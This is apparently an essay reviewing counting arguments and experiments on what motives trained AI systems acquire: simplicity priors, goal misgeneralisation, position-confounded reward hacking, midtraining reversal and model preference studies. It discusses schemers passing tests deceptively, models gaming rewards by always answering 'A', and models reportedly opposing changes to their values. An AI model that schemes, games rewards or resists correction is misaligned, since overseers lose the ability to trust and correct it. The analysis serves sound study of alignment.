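Many people who defend counting arguments do not treat all systems as equally likely. They give simpler ones more probability, often with the Solomonoff prior in mind. Imagine a computer that reads its program one bit at a time, while somebody tosses a coin to choose each bit. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^-L, so each extra bit halves its chance. The probability of a system x is the total for all the programs p that produce it on the computer U:

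P(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p with U(p) = x

Giving every string of bits the same probability therefore makes short programs more probable. In the comments under Belrose and Pope's essay, Byrnes called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", because a shorter specification leaves more bits free to take any value.

This makes no difference to the robots while every description is 320 bits long. But suppose that a factory tosses a coin after each drive to decide whether to add another. Half its robots will have one drive, a quarter will have two, and only about one in 500,000 will have 20 or more. If it still picks all triggers with equal probability, the chance that all of a robot's drives are human-like is

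(1/2)(0.039) + (1/4)(0.039)^2 + (1/8)(0.039)^3 + … ≈ 2%

This is far more than 7 × 10^-29, but only because most of these robots have so few drives. A robot that cares only about laughter has a human-like drive, but many people would find it stranger than a robot with 19 human-like drives and one odd one. A simplicity-weighted prior gives more probability to single-minded systems. Similarly, Bostrom expected simple goals to be easier to build, and Byrnes expects the simplest possible goal to be obviously misaligned.

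The results also depend on the language. Including care for kin reduces a description's probability by a factor of 1,024 in the toy language and about 10^1505 in the pixel language. Belrose and Pope point out that if a language is efficient, meaning that it gives likely things short descriptions, then "simple" just means "likely". Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity" and warns against confusing it with the simplicity of a system's algorithm.

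Carlsmith suggests asking how many parameters a goal requires in a trained network. Whatever it wants, a capable AI will have to understand concepts such as honesty and reward, so a goal needs only enough extra parameters to point to a concept the network already has. A network with 2^50 concepts can give each one its own 50-bit label. If each bit uses one parameter, pointing to an ordinary concept instead of the simplest one takes at most about 50 more parameters, or one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith therefore thinks the simplicity advantage of scheming may be very small.

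Although 50 bits is a small share of the network's capacity, it makes a goal about 10^15 times less likely under the coin-tossing prior. Which comparison is relevant depends on why training favours simple goals, if it does. If the only reason is that they leave more parameters for other tasks, their advantage is tiny. It could be enormous if training favours simple goals even over others that score equally well. But if that bias were very strong, and maximising hydrogen were the simplest long-term goal, we might expect a model trained to collect gold coins to maximise hydrogen instead. Carlsmith is sceptical of predictions like this.

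The Solomonoff prior also ignores how long a program takes to run. A "speed prior" penalises slow programs, and Byrnes grants that this counts against scheming, since a deceptive system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. He thinks the effect could be negligible. Hubinger concedes that the Solomonoff prior is a poor guide to neural networks and says he used it only to expose a mistake in reasoning. Measurements of which functions networks tend to learn are a better guide to what training favours.

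### Combining a count with evidence

A prior is only a starting point. Bayes' theorem shows how to revise it:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. A ratio of two doubles the odds of the first hypothesis relative to the second, which is one bit of evidence. A ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged.

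Suppose we start with the first factory's figure, odds of about 7 × 10^-29 that a robot's drives are all human-like. Each drive adds log2(1,024/40), or 4.68 bits, of improbability, so 20 drives add about 94 bits. If we then get 94 bits of evidence for human-like drives, we multiply the odds by 2^94, or about 2 × 10^28. That raises them to roughly 1.4 to 1, a probability of about 58%. Another seven bits would raise the probability above 99%.

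Ninety-four bits of information can be easy to get. Three ten-digit phone numbers contain about 100 bits, and a friend can read them out in under a minute. Anyone who could read a robot's drive description would know at once whether its triggers were human-like. A language model has no such description to read, so evidence about its motives has to come from its behaviour, its internal workings or knowledge of its training.

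Carlsmith does a similar calculation for gradient descent. He imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like goal, and supposes that each training step can rule out at least half of the possible goals. Selecting a non-schemer would then take only about 100 extra steps, while a large training run might have more than a million. But this works only if the steps favour non-schemers. If schemers and non-schemers get the same score, a million steps that improve the score may not separate them.

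Another LessWrong post describes the same trade-off in terms of free energy, a concept from physics. A gas tends to fill a room because there are many more ways for it to be spread out than to be in one corner, while gravity pulls it down. Similarly, a kind of mind is more likely if it includes more possible minds, while training favours minds that perform well. In the simplest version, a kind with N systems, each with a training error of E, gets a weight proportional to N × e^(-E/T), where T measures how random the selection is. The kind with the lowest free energy, E − T ln N, is the most likely.

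At the first factory, the other lists outnumber the all-human-like ones by a factor of about e^65, so the two groups would be equally likely only if the human-like lists had an error lower by 65T. This is the 94-bit calculation in different units. One reader objected that the physics gave no real insight into how strong the two effects are, and the author agreed that "free energy" was probably the wrong term. The formula also applies only to processes that select systems in this way, and gradient descent does so approximately at best.

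Finding evidence that favours one hypothesis over the other is the hard part. A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay mentions an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a system was trained on a video game. The coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right rather than to get the coin. More levels of that kind would not have helped, since both strategies work equally well on them. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem.

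Advanced AI could make this harder. As Byrnes points out, a sufficiently capable schemer would give the right answers during training whatever its real goal was. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a robot with alien drives would see through an entire series of tests and pass them all. Passing the tests then gives a likelihood ratio of at most 100, or less than seven bits of evidence, however many tests there are.

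Uncertainty about which factory made a robot also affects the prior. Suppose there is a 99% chance that it came from the first factory and a 1% chance that it came from the second. The chance that its drives are all human-like is then at least 1% of 36%, or about 0.36%. That 1% chance removes 85 of the 94 bits, and about eight bits of evidence would make up the rest.

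## Checking the probabilities against experiments on neural networks

While a robot factory can decide how likely each set of drives is, nobody sets the probabilities of what a neural network will learn. Researchers can estimate those probabilities for small networks by making a great many of them and recording what each one does.

### Random networks and simple functions

Suppose a robot decides whether to enter a room by checking seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether its owner is inside and whether music is playing. Seven facts have 2^7 = 128 combinations. A complete rule gives an answer for each combination, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible rules. "Enter if the owner is inside" is one of them, but most of the others look like the results of 128 coin tosses.

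Mathematicians call such rules Boolean functions. In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. It could represent almost all of the 2^128 possible functions. They gave it random parameters 10 billion times, without training it, and counted how often each function came up. They did the same with 10 million samples for each of several other ways of choosing the parameters.

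Some functions came up many times in the 10 billion draws. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^-39, and the draws would almost certainly never have produced the same function twice. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, which here gives the r-th most common function a probability of 1/(r ln N), where N is the number of functions. Since ln(2^128) is about 88.7, the most common function should appear in about 1.1% of draws, 4 × 10^36 times as often as if all functions were equally likely. The common functions were all simple, meaning that their lists of 128 answers compressed well.

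Most of this curve is an extrapolation, because 10 billion draws give little information about functions rarer than one in 10 billion. If the curve holds for the rarest functions too, about half of the probability belongs to the 10^19 most common functions. These are a tiny share of all the functions but far too many to list, so the result of a draw is still hard to predict.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested whether the bias towards simple functions is what lets trained networks handle new cases, which random draws alone don't show. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, they used a type of network whose bias they could weaken by drawing its starting parameters from a wider range. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit any given set of 64 answers, and a learner that picked one at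 random did no better than chance. When the correct function was simple, the strongly biased networks made far fewer mistakes than the weakly biased ones, but all the networks did badly when it was very complex.

Even the weakly biased network was about 10^25 times as likely to produce one of the simplest functions as an average one. This bias was still too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the strongly biased network, each extra bit also roughly halves the probability of a given function, so the two effects cancel.

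The number of possibilities therefore does matter, and even a very strong preference can be too weak to outweigh it. At the first robot factory, the probability that all 20 drives are human-like was 7 × 10^-29. A preference that multiplied this by 10^25 would still leave it below 0.1%. Ordinary networks have a preference for simple functions that is strong enough to outweigh the number of possibilities, but these experiments did not measure any preference for human-like motives.

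### Whether training resembles random sampling

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which could strongly favour some functions over others, regardless of how common they are among random networks. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by training between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment. They stopped training each network once it got every training example right, then recorded how it labelled a set of test items. They compared the frequency of each labelling with an estimate of how often it would occur among random networks that also fit the training examples.

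Finding such random networks directly would take far too long, so the estimate came from a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. The two sets of probabilities were close for several kinds of network and for tasks including handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. Smaller differences depended on settings such as how many examples the network processed at a time.

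If the result extends to larger models, counting parameter settings, as Hubinger proposes, gives a reasonable first guess at what training favours. But the tasks had only two labels, and the networks were tiny by current standards. The match may also depend on the training method. In an earlier comparison on Boolean functions, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to use variants of gradient descent because the plain version never got all the training examples right.

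### The chance of drawing a language model at random

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) presents a method that works on larger networks. The method changes a trained network's parameters in a random direction until the network's predictions differ from the original ones by more than a small fixed amount. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the size of the surrounding region in which the network behaves almost the same. The method then calculates the probability that the random parameter values used to start training would fall in that region.

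The chance of drawing Pythia 31M, a small language model, at random was about one in 10^360,000,000, or roughly 1.2 billion bits of improbability, compared with 94 bits for the all-human-like robots. Training still produced Pythia, because the training data supplied the missing information. So a tiny chance of drawing a system at random is no evidence that training can't produce it. Gyges makes a similar point by noting that a large untrained network outputs nothing or white noise.

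Comparing the figures for two networks is more informative than looking at one figure alone. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by also training it to fail on a separate set of pictures. Both did well on the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network occupied a smaller region of parameter space. This fits what they call the volume hypothesis, that among networks with low error, training tends to find behaviours that take up more of that space. They think the strongest version, in which training samples exactly in proportion to volume, is probably false for real networks.

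The estimates are very uncertain. The simplest form of the method usually underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude, because a region can extend much further in a few directions than in the rest. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling those directions more often, but they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volume. They also count only settings that they can reach in a straight line from the trained network without its behaviour changing much along the way. A direct test of Carlsmith's question would have to compare a scheming network with an honest one, but Scherlis and Belrose mention detecting scheming only as a hope for the future.

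### How many examples it takes to narrow down a large set

A standard result in learning theory shows how much evidence is needed to narrow down a large set of possibilities. Suppose the robot factory wants one particular drive description but can specify it only through examples, each pairing a situation with the choice the intended robot would make. The factory will accept any description that matches all the examples.

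Let H be the set of possible descriptions, |H| the number of descriptions in it, and m the number of examples. The factory will tolerate an error rate of up to ε, and accepts a risk of δ that the description it ends up with has a higher one.

1. Call a description bad if it makes the wrong choice in more than a fraction ε of situations. It gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε.
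2. It gets m independent examples right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm).
3. There are at most |H| bad descriptions, so the probability that at least one of them passes is no more than |H|e^(−εm).
4. That probability is no more than δ if

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

The result holds if H is finite and contains the intended description, and if the examples contain no mistakes and are drawn independently from the same mix of situations that the robot will face later. It holds however the factory chooses among the passing descriptions, even if it always picks the worst.

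With ε and δ both at 0.01, the 320-bit toy language needs (221.8 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 22,600 examples. Each additional bit doubles the number of descriptions but adds only about 69 examples:

| Length of description | Possible descriptions | Examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 bits (the first household robot) | 256 | about 1,000 |
| 320 bits (the toy language) | 2 × 10^96 | about 22,600 |
| 8,192 bits (one kilobyte) | 10^2466 | about 568,000 |
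| 600,000 bits (30,000 lines of code at 20 bits each) | 10^180,618 | about 42 million |

So exponentially more possibilities require only proportionally more data. The result doesn't tell the factory how to find a description that passes, though.

For neural networks, the formula can greatly overestimate how much data they need. For the Boolean functions, it gives about 9,300 examples, although there are only 128 different inputs. Mingard and colleagues showed why by discarding every network whose function was more complex than a chosen limit. When they raised the limit, the error of the learner that picked at random rose steadily, as the formula predicts, but the error of the strongly biased network hardly changed once the limit was high enough to include the correct function.

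But the guarantee covers only situations like those in training. Suppose that in every training example, the sound of laughter comes from the kitchen. A robot that likes laughter and one that likes kitchens will both get all 22,600 examples right, and would also get 22 million right. If the owner then laughs in the garden, the two robots will go to different places. Even when the mix of situations is the same as in training, the formula allows 1% of choices to be wrong and doesn't limit how much harm those choices do.

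### The coin experiment

The game-playing system that learned to go right instead of getting the coin failed in this way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained it on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to avoid enemies and obstacles. When the researchers moved the coin, the system still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

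In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though the reward was correct throughout. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes more generally that a system trained in an environment that fits two goals may pursue the wrong one elsewhere. How likely this is depends on which goal the training process favours.

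Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels reduced it further.

People have drawn opposite lessons from these results. Langosco and colleagues concluded that training a system on the right reward does not guarantee that the system will pursue it, and that advanced systems' goals may be very hard to predict if their tasks offer many substitutes for the intended goal. The commenter who raised the experiment under Belrose and Pope's essay emphasised how easily the problem was fixed. An enormous number of bizarre rules would also have fitted the levels with the moved coins, yet the system learned to go for the coin.

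The two lessons are compatible. If every rule that fitted the training levels had been equally likely, the system would almost certainly have learned neither "go right" nor "get the coin". Instead, it learned to go right when the levels didn't separate the two goals, and mostly learned to get the coin when they did. This counts against treating an AI's motives as if they were picked at random, with equal chances, from everything that fits its training. It also gives developers a more specific worry, that a simple substitute may fit the training as well as the goal they intended.

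The repair was easy partly because the researchers knew what to vary. It was harder in another game, where a mouse had to find cheese that was at first always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within larger and larger regions around that corner, the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

The coin system did not seem to have a single goal, either. One part estimated how much reward to expect, and another chose the moves. The estimates were highest at the wall that ended each level, and they did not differ noticeably between levels with and without a visible coin. But when the researchers let the player pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 trials in which it got that far. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, which supports Belrose and Pope's doubt that a trained network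 has one slot for its goal.

### Newer tests on language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) studied a similar ambiguity in language models. They used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice maths problems whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them on problems with the answers shuffled. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, compared with 67% for a copy trained on shuffled answers. Larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, but the accuracy of a Llama model with eight billion parameters fell from 82% to 31%, so size alone did not prevent the failure.

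Some models could still do the maths. For example, one model correctly calculated that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but then answered A.

Mishra and colleagues also asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The 1.5-billion-parameter model chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when it was option A, and never when it was option B. Someone who had tried only the first order might have mistaken a habit of picking option A for a murderous motive. This was a single question, and most of the other models rarely or never chose killing.

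Further training on shuffled answers stopped some models from favouring answer A. Others solved maths problems again but still favoured A in other subjects.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) reports a test in which models of up to 110 billion parameters chose which ship to send on a trading run. Some had first read documents about dispatchers who follow a fairness charter, and others had read about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the researchers made the motives conflict, the models usually acted on the one they had read about. The first group followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the most profitable ship 92% of the time.

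The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter group now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit group chose profit 46% of the time.

A small share of the examples can explain a reversal this large. For the charter group, the profit motive now fitted all 8,192 examples, while the charter fitted only 8,028. If each of the other 164 provided one bit of evidence, together they would multiply the odds in favour of profit by 2^164, or about 2 × 10^49. A small share of unusual examples taught the CoinRun system the intended goal, but a similar share was enough to override the intended goal here, so a few mistaken examples in a developer's data could do the same.

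In ordinary chat tests, the charter group scored about the same on knowledge and endorsement of the charter with and without the 164 examples, so talking to the models would not have revealed the change. Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use different methods from theirs.

### What small networks can show about motives

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to measuring motives directly. They trained 108 small networks to reach objects in mazes, such as a red cross, and trained most of them on one object and then on another. They then offered each network pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen in training, and recorded which object it reached first.

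The networks' choices were surprisingly consistent, given that nothing in training had required consistent preferences. Brown and Young used some of a network's choices to give each object a score, much like a chess rating. For about 90% of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the network would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. A model with a few variables could predict much of this from a network's training history.

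Such predictions depend on knowing which features a network learns easily, and this can vary between similar experiments. Brown and Young's networks generally relied more on an object's shape than on its colour. Langosco and colleagues trained a system to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. As with the toy and pixel languages, what counts as simple depends on the system, and researchers have to determine this by experiment.

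None of these experiments measures how often training produces motives that humans would recognise. A bias towards simple goals doesn't imply recognisable motives, because "go right" and "choose A" are very simple goals that nobody wants for their own sake. The small networks also can't test Carlsmith's worry about scheming, since a network that only navigates mazes doesn't represent the fact that it is in training or plan for what to do afterwards.

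## Allowing for training on human data

By the time post-training begins, a language model has already learned from more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. The shared-data objection is that the size of mind-space is therefore irrelevant, because an AI that learns from human text will have motives close to human ones. This is an objection to the fourth step of the size argument, which is that an AI's drives are a draw from the whole set.

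Shared concepts alone would not be enough for this. A model could learn from people's writing what they want without acquiring any of their motives, and post-training could change any motives it did acquire.

### Data, design and distillation

Pope argues that the data matters more than the design of the network. Researchers invented the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to process language. With almost no changes, it can also recognise images, process audio and navigate video games. An image model differs from a language model mostly in its training data. Developers have few large collections of text to choose from, and much of what they use comes from one web archive, Common Crawl. Pope expects human minds to vary more than AI minds, because people's experiences vary more than AI companies' data does.

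Pope also thinks that some motives are much easier to instil than others, because a model learns a tendency roughly as well as its data demonstrates it. Yudkowsky's proposed test of alignment is to get an AI to copy a strawberry, identical down to the cells, without destroying the world. Many texts show people keeping promises, but none show anyone making such a copy. If Pope is right, an AI that cares only about copying strawberries would be hard to make even on purpose. But the models that Mishra and colleagues trained to answer "A" learned a habit that nobody had demonstrated to them, so rewards can instil at least a simple tendency without human examples.

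Cannell reaches a similar conclusion in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* by comparing the training of language models to distillation. Engineers distil a network by training a second network on examples of the first one's inputs and outputs, which they can do without seeing the first one's parameters. Human writing records some of the outputs of human brains, so Cannell describes training on the internet as partly distilling human minds. He says this view correctly predicted that language models would share human weaknesses, such as trouble with multiplication and susceptibility to flattery. He calls the width of mind-space "completely irrelevant", though he adds that this doesn't show AI will be aligned by default.

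Some shared weaknesses are stronger evidence of human influence than others. A network might be bad at multiplication for reasons that have nothing to do with people, but susceptibility to flattery is harder to explain without human text. The distillation is also partial, because people write down only a small part of what they think, and the internet includes advertisements, lies and the speeches of fictional murderers. Learning to continue all of this text doesn't by itself give a network the drives of any one person.

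### Faces among pixel arrays

Image models show that training can find a very small target. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, takes about 25 million bits, so there are about 10^7,575,668 such images. Nearly all of them look like static on an old television. A photograph of this size typically compresses to about 200 kilobytes, or 1.6 million bits. There are only about 10^481,648 files of that length, so photographs are a tiny share of all images, and faces are a small share of photographs. An image model that picked images at random would almost certainly never produce a face.

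Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out a single component could ruin the result. For example, an AI that had every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with endless repetitions of one perfect moment. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong, yet image models trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might do so, and a person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, but a network that learns from many examples makes different and usually smaller mistakes. On a website of generated faces, Grace found almost none that were badly deformed.

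In *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds*, Wolfram describes images from a generative model that he had not steered toward any particular subject. Some looked like abstract patterns and others seemed to contain landscapes or human forms, but none looked like random pixels.

Critics of Grace's example object that an image model produces typical faces, while a powerful agent searches for whatever scores highest. They doubt that the image a network rated most facelike would look human. Suppose a robot learns to recognise laughter from recordings and is rewarded whenever it hears some. It may classify every ordinary sound correctly, but if it can produce any sound it likes, it may find an electronic squeal that its detector rates above any human laugh. One defender of Grace answered that her example was about whether a network's picture of a face leaves out anything important,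 and was never meant to show that the picture would survive such a search. That seems a fair reading, but it means the example shows only that a network can learn a complicated human concept well. It leaves open what happens when a capable system searches for whatever fits that concept best according to the network.

The critics also point out that training a model to draw faces doesn't reward deception. When people train a model by rating its actions, it can raise its score by doing well or by making bad work look good. An image model that copies photographs can't raise its score in the second way.

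### Drive descriptions that point to existing concepts

Training on human data also changes how long a drive description needs to be. The conditional description length of x given y, written C(x|y), is the length of the shortest description of x for a reader who already has y. It is related to ordinary description length by an inequality:

C(x) ≤ C(y) + C(x|y) + a small correction

The inequality holds because one way to describe x is to describe y first and then explain how to get from y to x. The correction covers the few extra bits needed to mark where the first part ends.

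Describing care for kin took 5,000 bits in the pixel language. If the factory starts with a pretrained model that already has the concept, it only has to give the concept's label. With Carlsmith's 50-bit labels for 2^50 concepts, and six more bits for the sign and strength, a drive takes 56 bits. Twenty drives take 1,120 bits, compared with about 100,000 to define 20 such concepts from pixels. The definitions are now in the model's parameters, where training put them, so no programmer has to write them.

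Training on human data helps with the problem that alien drives could be far simpler than human ones. Under the coin-tossing prior, the probability of picking out care for kin rises from 2^-5,000 to 2^-50. But a label for gravel sorting is just as short, because people also write about gravel. Human motives therefore become easy to specify but are still unlikely to be picked at random. If a billion of the model's 2^50 concepts are things that people want for their own sake, a randomly chosen label would point to one of them about once in a million tries.

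Training on human text could make common human aims likely because people in the text pursue them so often. A hungry man in a story usually looks for food and rarely sorts gravel, and a model has to learn this to predict the story well. In the most efficient code, something with probability p takes log2(1/p) bits to specify. An aim that half of all characters have would therefore take one bit, and an aim that one in a million has would take about 20. If post-training starts from these probabilities, it begins with a strong preference for common human aims.

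Byrnes roughly estimated how much post-training can add. He supposed that pretraining uses 400 trillion bits of information to turn a network that treats every string as equally likely into one that produces typical internet text. Human feedback then uses perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 bits to turn that network into a bland, chipper chatbot. He thought the feedback contained too little information to build anything interesting from scratch, but enough to make things already in the network more or less prominent. Another participant objected that models look very different before and after such feedback. Byrnes agreed that it obviously changed their output, and said that his argument wasn't rigorous.

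His figures are better evidence about where a model's knowledge comes from than about its motives. Ten thousand bits is more than the kilobyte in the opening example and about 30 times the length of a toy drive description. At 56 bits per drive, it is enough to specify nearly 180 drives. That is too few bits for human feedback to teach a network what a relative is, but once the network knows, the feedback could in principle give it an entirely new set of aims. It took 164 examples to reverse the motives of Baines and colleagues' trading models, so choosing between two motives that a model already understands may take very little data.

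### Whether models share representations

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation. Researchers can compare two networks by giving them the same inputs and checking whether both place the same pairs close together. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when one model learns from text and another from pictures. They argued that this happens because the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

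*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is overwhelming evidence that representations converge, and extends this claim to the human brain. It also says there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among inputs in two networks. Each network represents an input as a list of numbers, and CKA scores rise when these lists are long compared with the number of inputs, even if the networks are unrelated. Larger models have longer lists. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances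 to match well by luck. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances, while networks with 24 and 32 layers give 768.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that each caption went with the wrong picture, and repeated the comparison many times. They treated similarity as real only if it exceeded the level that shuffling typically produced. They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, and the similarity scores no longer rose systematically with model size.

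A different measure was much less affected by the correction. For each input, it counts how many of the ten nearest other inputs in one network are also among the ten nearest in the other. Unrelated networks of any size would share about 10 in 1,023, or 1%. The correlation between this overlap and ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. As ability rose, the models became more alike in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Two robots might both place laughter near singing and far from a car alarm, but differ in how much nearer the singing is. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They found the same pattern when comparing language models with models trained on video, as long as the video models were large enough.

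Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for the best match among layers can itself make the convergence in CKA disappear, and that global convergence is therefore still an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. It compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA similarity of 0.864 among untrained models but only 0.612 among trained ones. Some of the similarity must therefore come from the networks' shared design, and training made the models less alike by this measure. Gröger and colleagues found that CKA scores are inflated, so the high score for untrained models may also be partly an artefact. The similarity that remained was mostly in how the models processed their inputs and did not extend to how they reasoned about them.

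Still, the agreement about neighbours is hard to explain if models form their concepts independently, so it supports the part of the shared-data objection that concerns concepts. But we can infer little about aims from it, because a list of neighbours doesn't show which inputs a system would try to bring about. For example, a hunter and a conservationist can agree completely about which animals resemble deer while having different aims for deer.

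### Whether models share preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked each model which of two it would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders. They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y was

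P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If x has an average value of 2, y has an average value of 1, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes showed circular preferences. The models' values also became more alike as the models grew more capable. Mazeika and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two models' scores are in the same proportions and about 0 when they are unrelated. Two independent random lists of 500 scores centred on zero would nearly always have a similarity between −0.1 and 0.1. The models' preferences were therefore far from independent draws from the set of possible preferences.

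Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the cause is overlapping pretraining data, but they did not test this. Companies also use similar methods in post-training, and newer models may have learned from the output of older ones. To separate these explanations, researchers could train models of the same design on different bodies of text with identical post-training, and then on the same text with different post-training.

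Models that agree with one another may still disagree with people. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, but they were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion, and they discounted future rewards in an uneven way that was closer to how people do it. Few people would endorse the disturbing results, but even those are not obviously alien, because valuing some nations over others is a common human fault.

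Later studies give more reason to doubt that these preferences amount to motives. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted similar values for seven newer models on religions, animals, countries and policies. The values predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, but the study reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model favours different countries depending on the setting it is used in. A motive that guides action should affect more than questionnaire answers and should not depend heavily on the setting.

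Models also differ in their financial preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models chose among risky investments with few contradictions, but that estimates of their preferences differed by nearly a factor of four between model families, enough for two models to invest the same savings differently. Some models also changed how they divided money between identical investments when the labels or positions changed. Models trained on shared data can evidently still differ considerably, and can have habits unrelated to what people want.

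Other researchers have looked for convergence in what models write. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers reportedly fell into two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tried several methods and could not find the two groups with any of them. They also objected to using answers to unrelated requests as the baseline for similarity, because two metaphors about time will naturally resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this, but different prompts reliably made the answers more varied. They left open whether the hivemind is real.

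Comparing the variety of models' responses with that of people's is more useful for seeing how models differ from people. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested ten models on tasks that people had already done. In one task, people had chosen which of 88 colours they most associated with words such as "chalk" and "obligation", twice for each word. The repeated choices make it possible to compare how much one person's answers vary with how much answers vary between people. Murthy and colleagues simulated groups of individuals by varying the prompts or adding randomness, and no model matched the variety of the human group. Models trained on human or AI feedback were generally more uniform than versions without that training.

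This fits Pope's expectation that AI minds will be less spread out than human ones. But AI minds could be very similar to each other and still be unlike human minds, as with twenty robots that all love gravel.

### A predictor and the characters it predicts

One critic of Cannell argued that his reasoning proves too much, because it would also apply to AIXI. AIXI is an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that makes predictions using the Solomonoff prior and chooses whatever it expects to bring the most reward. Given enough human text, it would predict the text extremely well, perhaps by simulating whole human brains. Yet it would still pursue only its reward, whatever that was, so even perfect prediction of human writing does not require sharing human goals.

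Cannell accepted much of this. He noted that AIXI agents with identical world models could still kill each other because their rewards differed. Humans also share most of their concepts and often have conflicting aims. He still claimed that human text contains plans and value judgements as well as concepts, so a model that imitates human thought can pick up values along with knowledge. Developers could then influence those values by choosing the text.

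This is more plausible for language models than for AIXI because of a difference that Byrnes points out. A person who hears someone speak predicts the next word without saying it, and imitates others only with some reason to want to. A pretrained language model that predicts a kind character's offer of help writes the offer. AIXI chooses its actions according to a separate reward, as would the brain-like systems that Byrnes expects. The critic's argument therefore applies much more directly to AIXI and those brain-like systems than to a language model that has only completed pretraining.

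However, a model that imitates people can imitate any of them, including swindlers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, we can predict what the model will do by asking what sort of character would behave as the training examples do. The possibilities are then limited to characters that human writing makes plausible, which include villains and science-fiction robots but exclude most possible minds.

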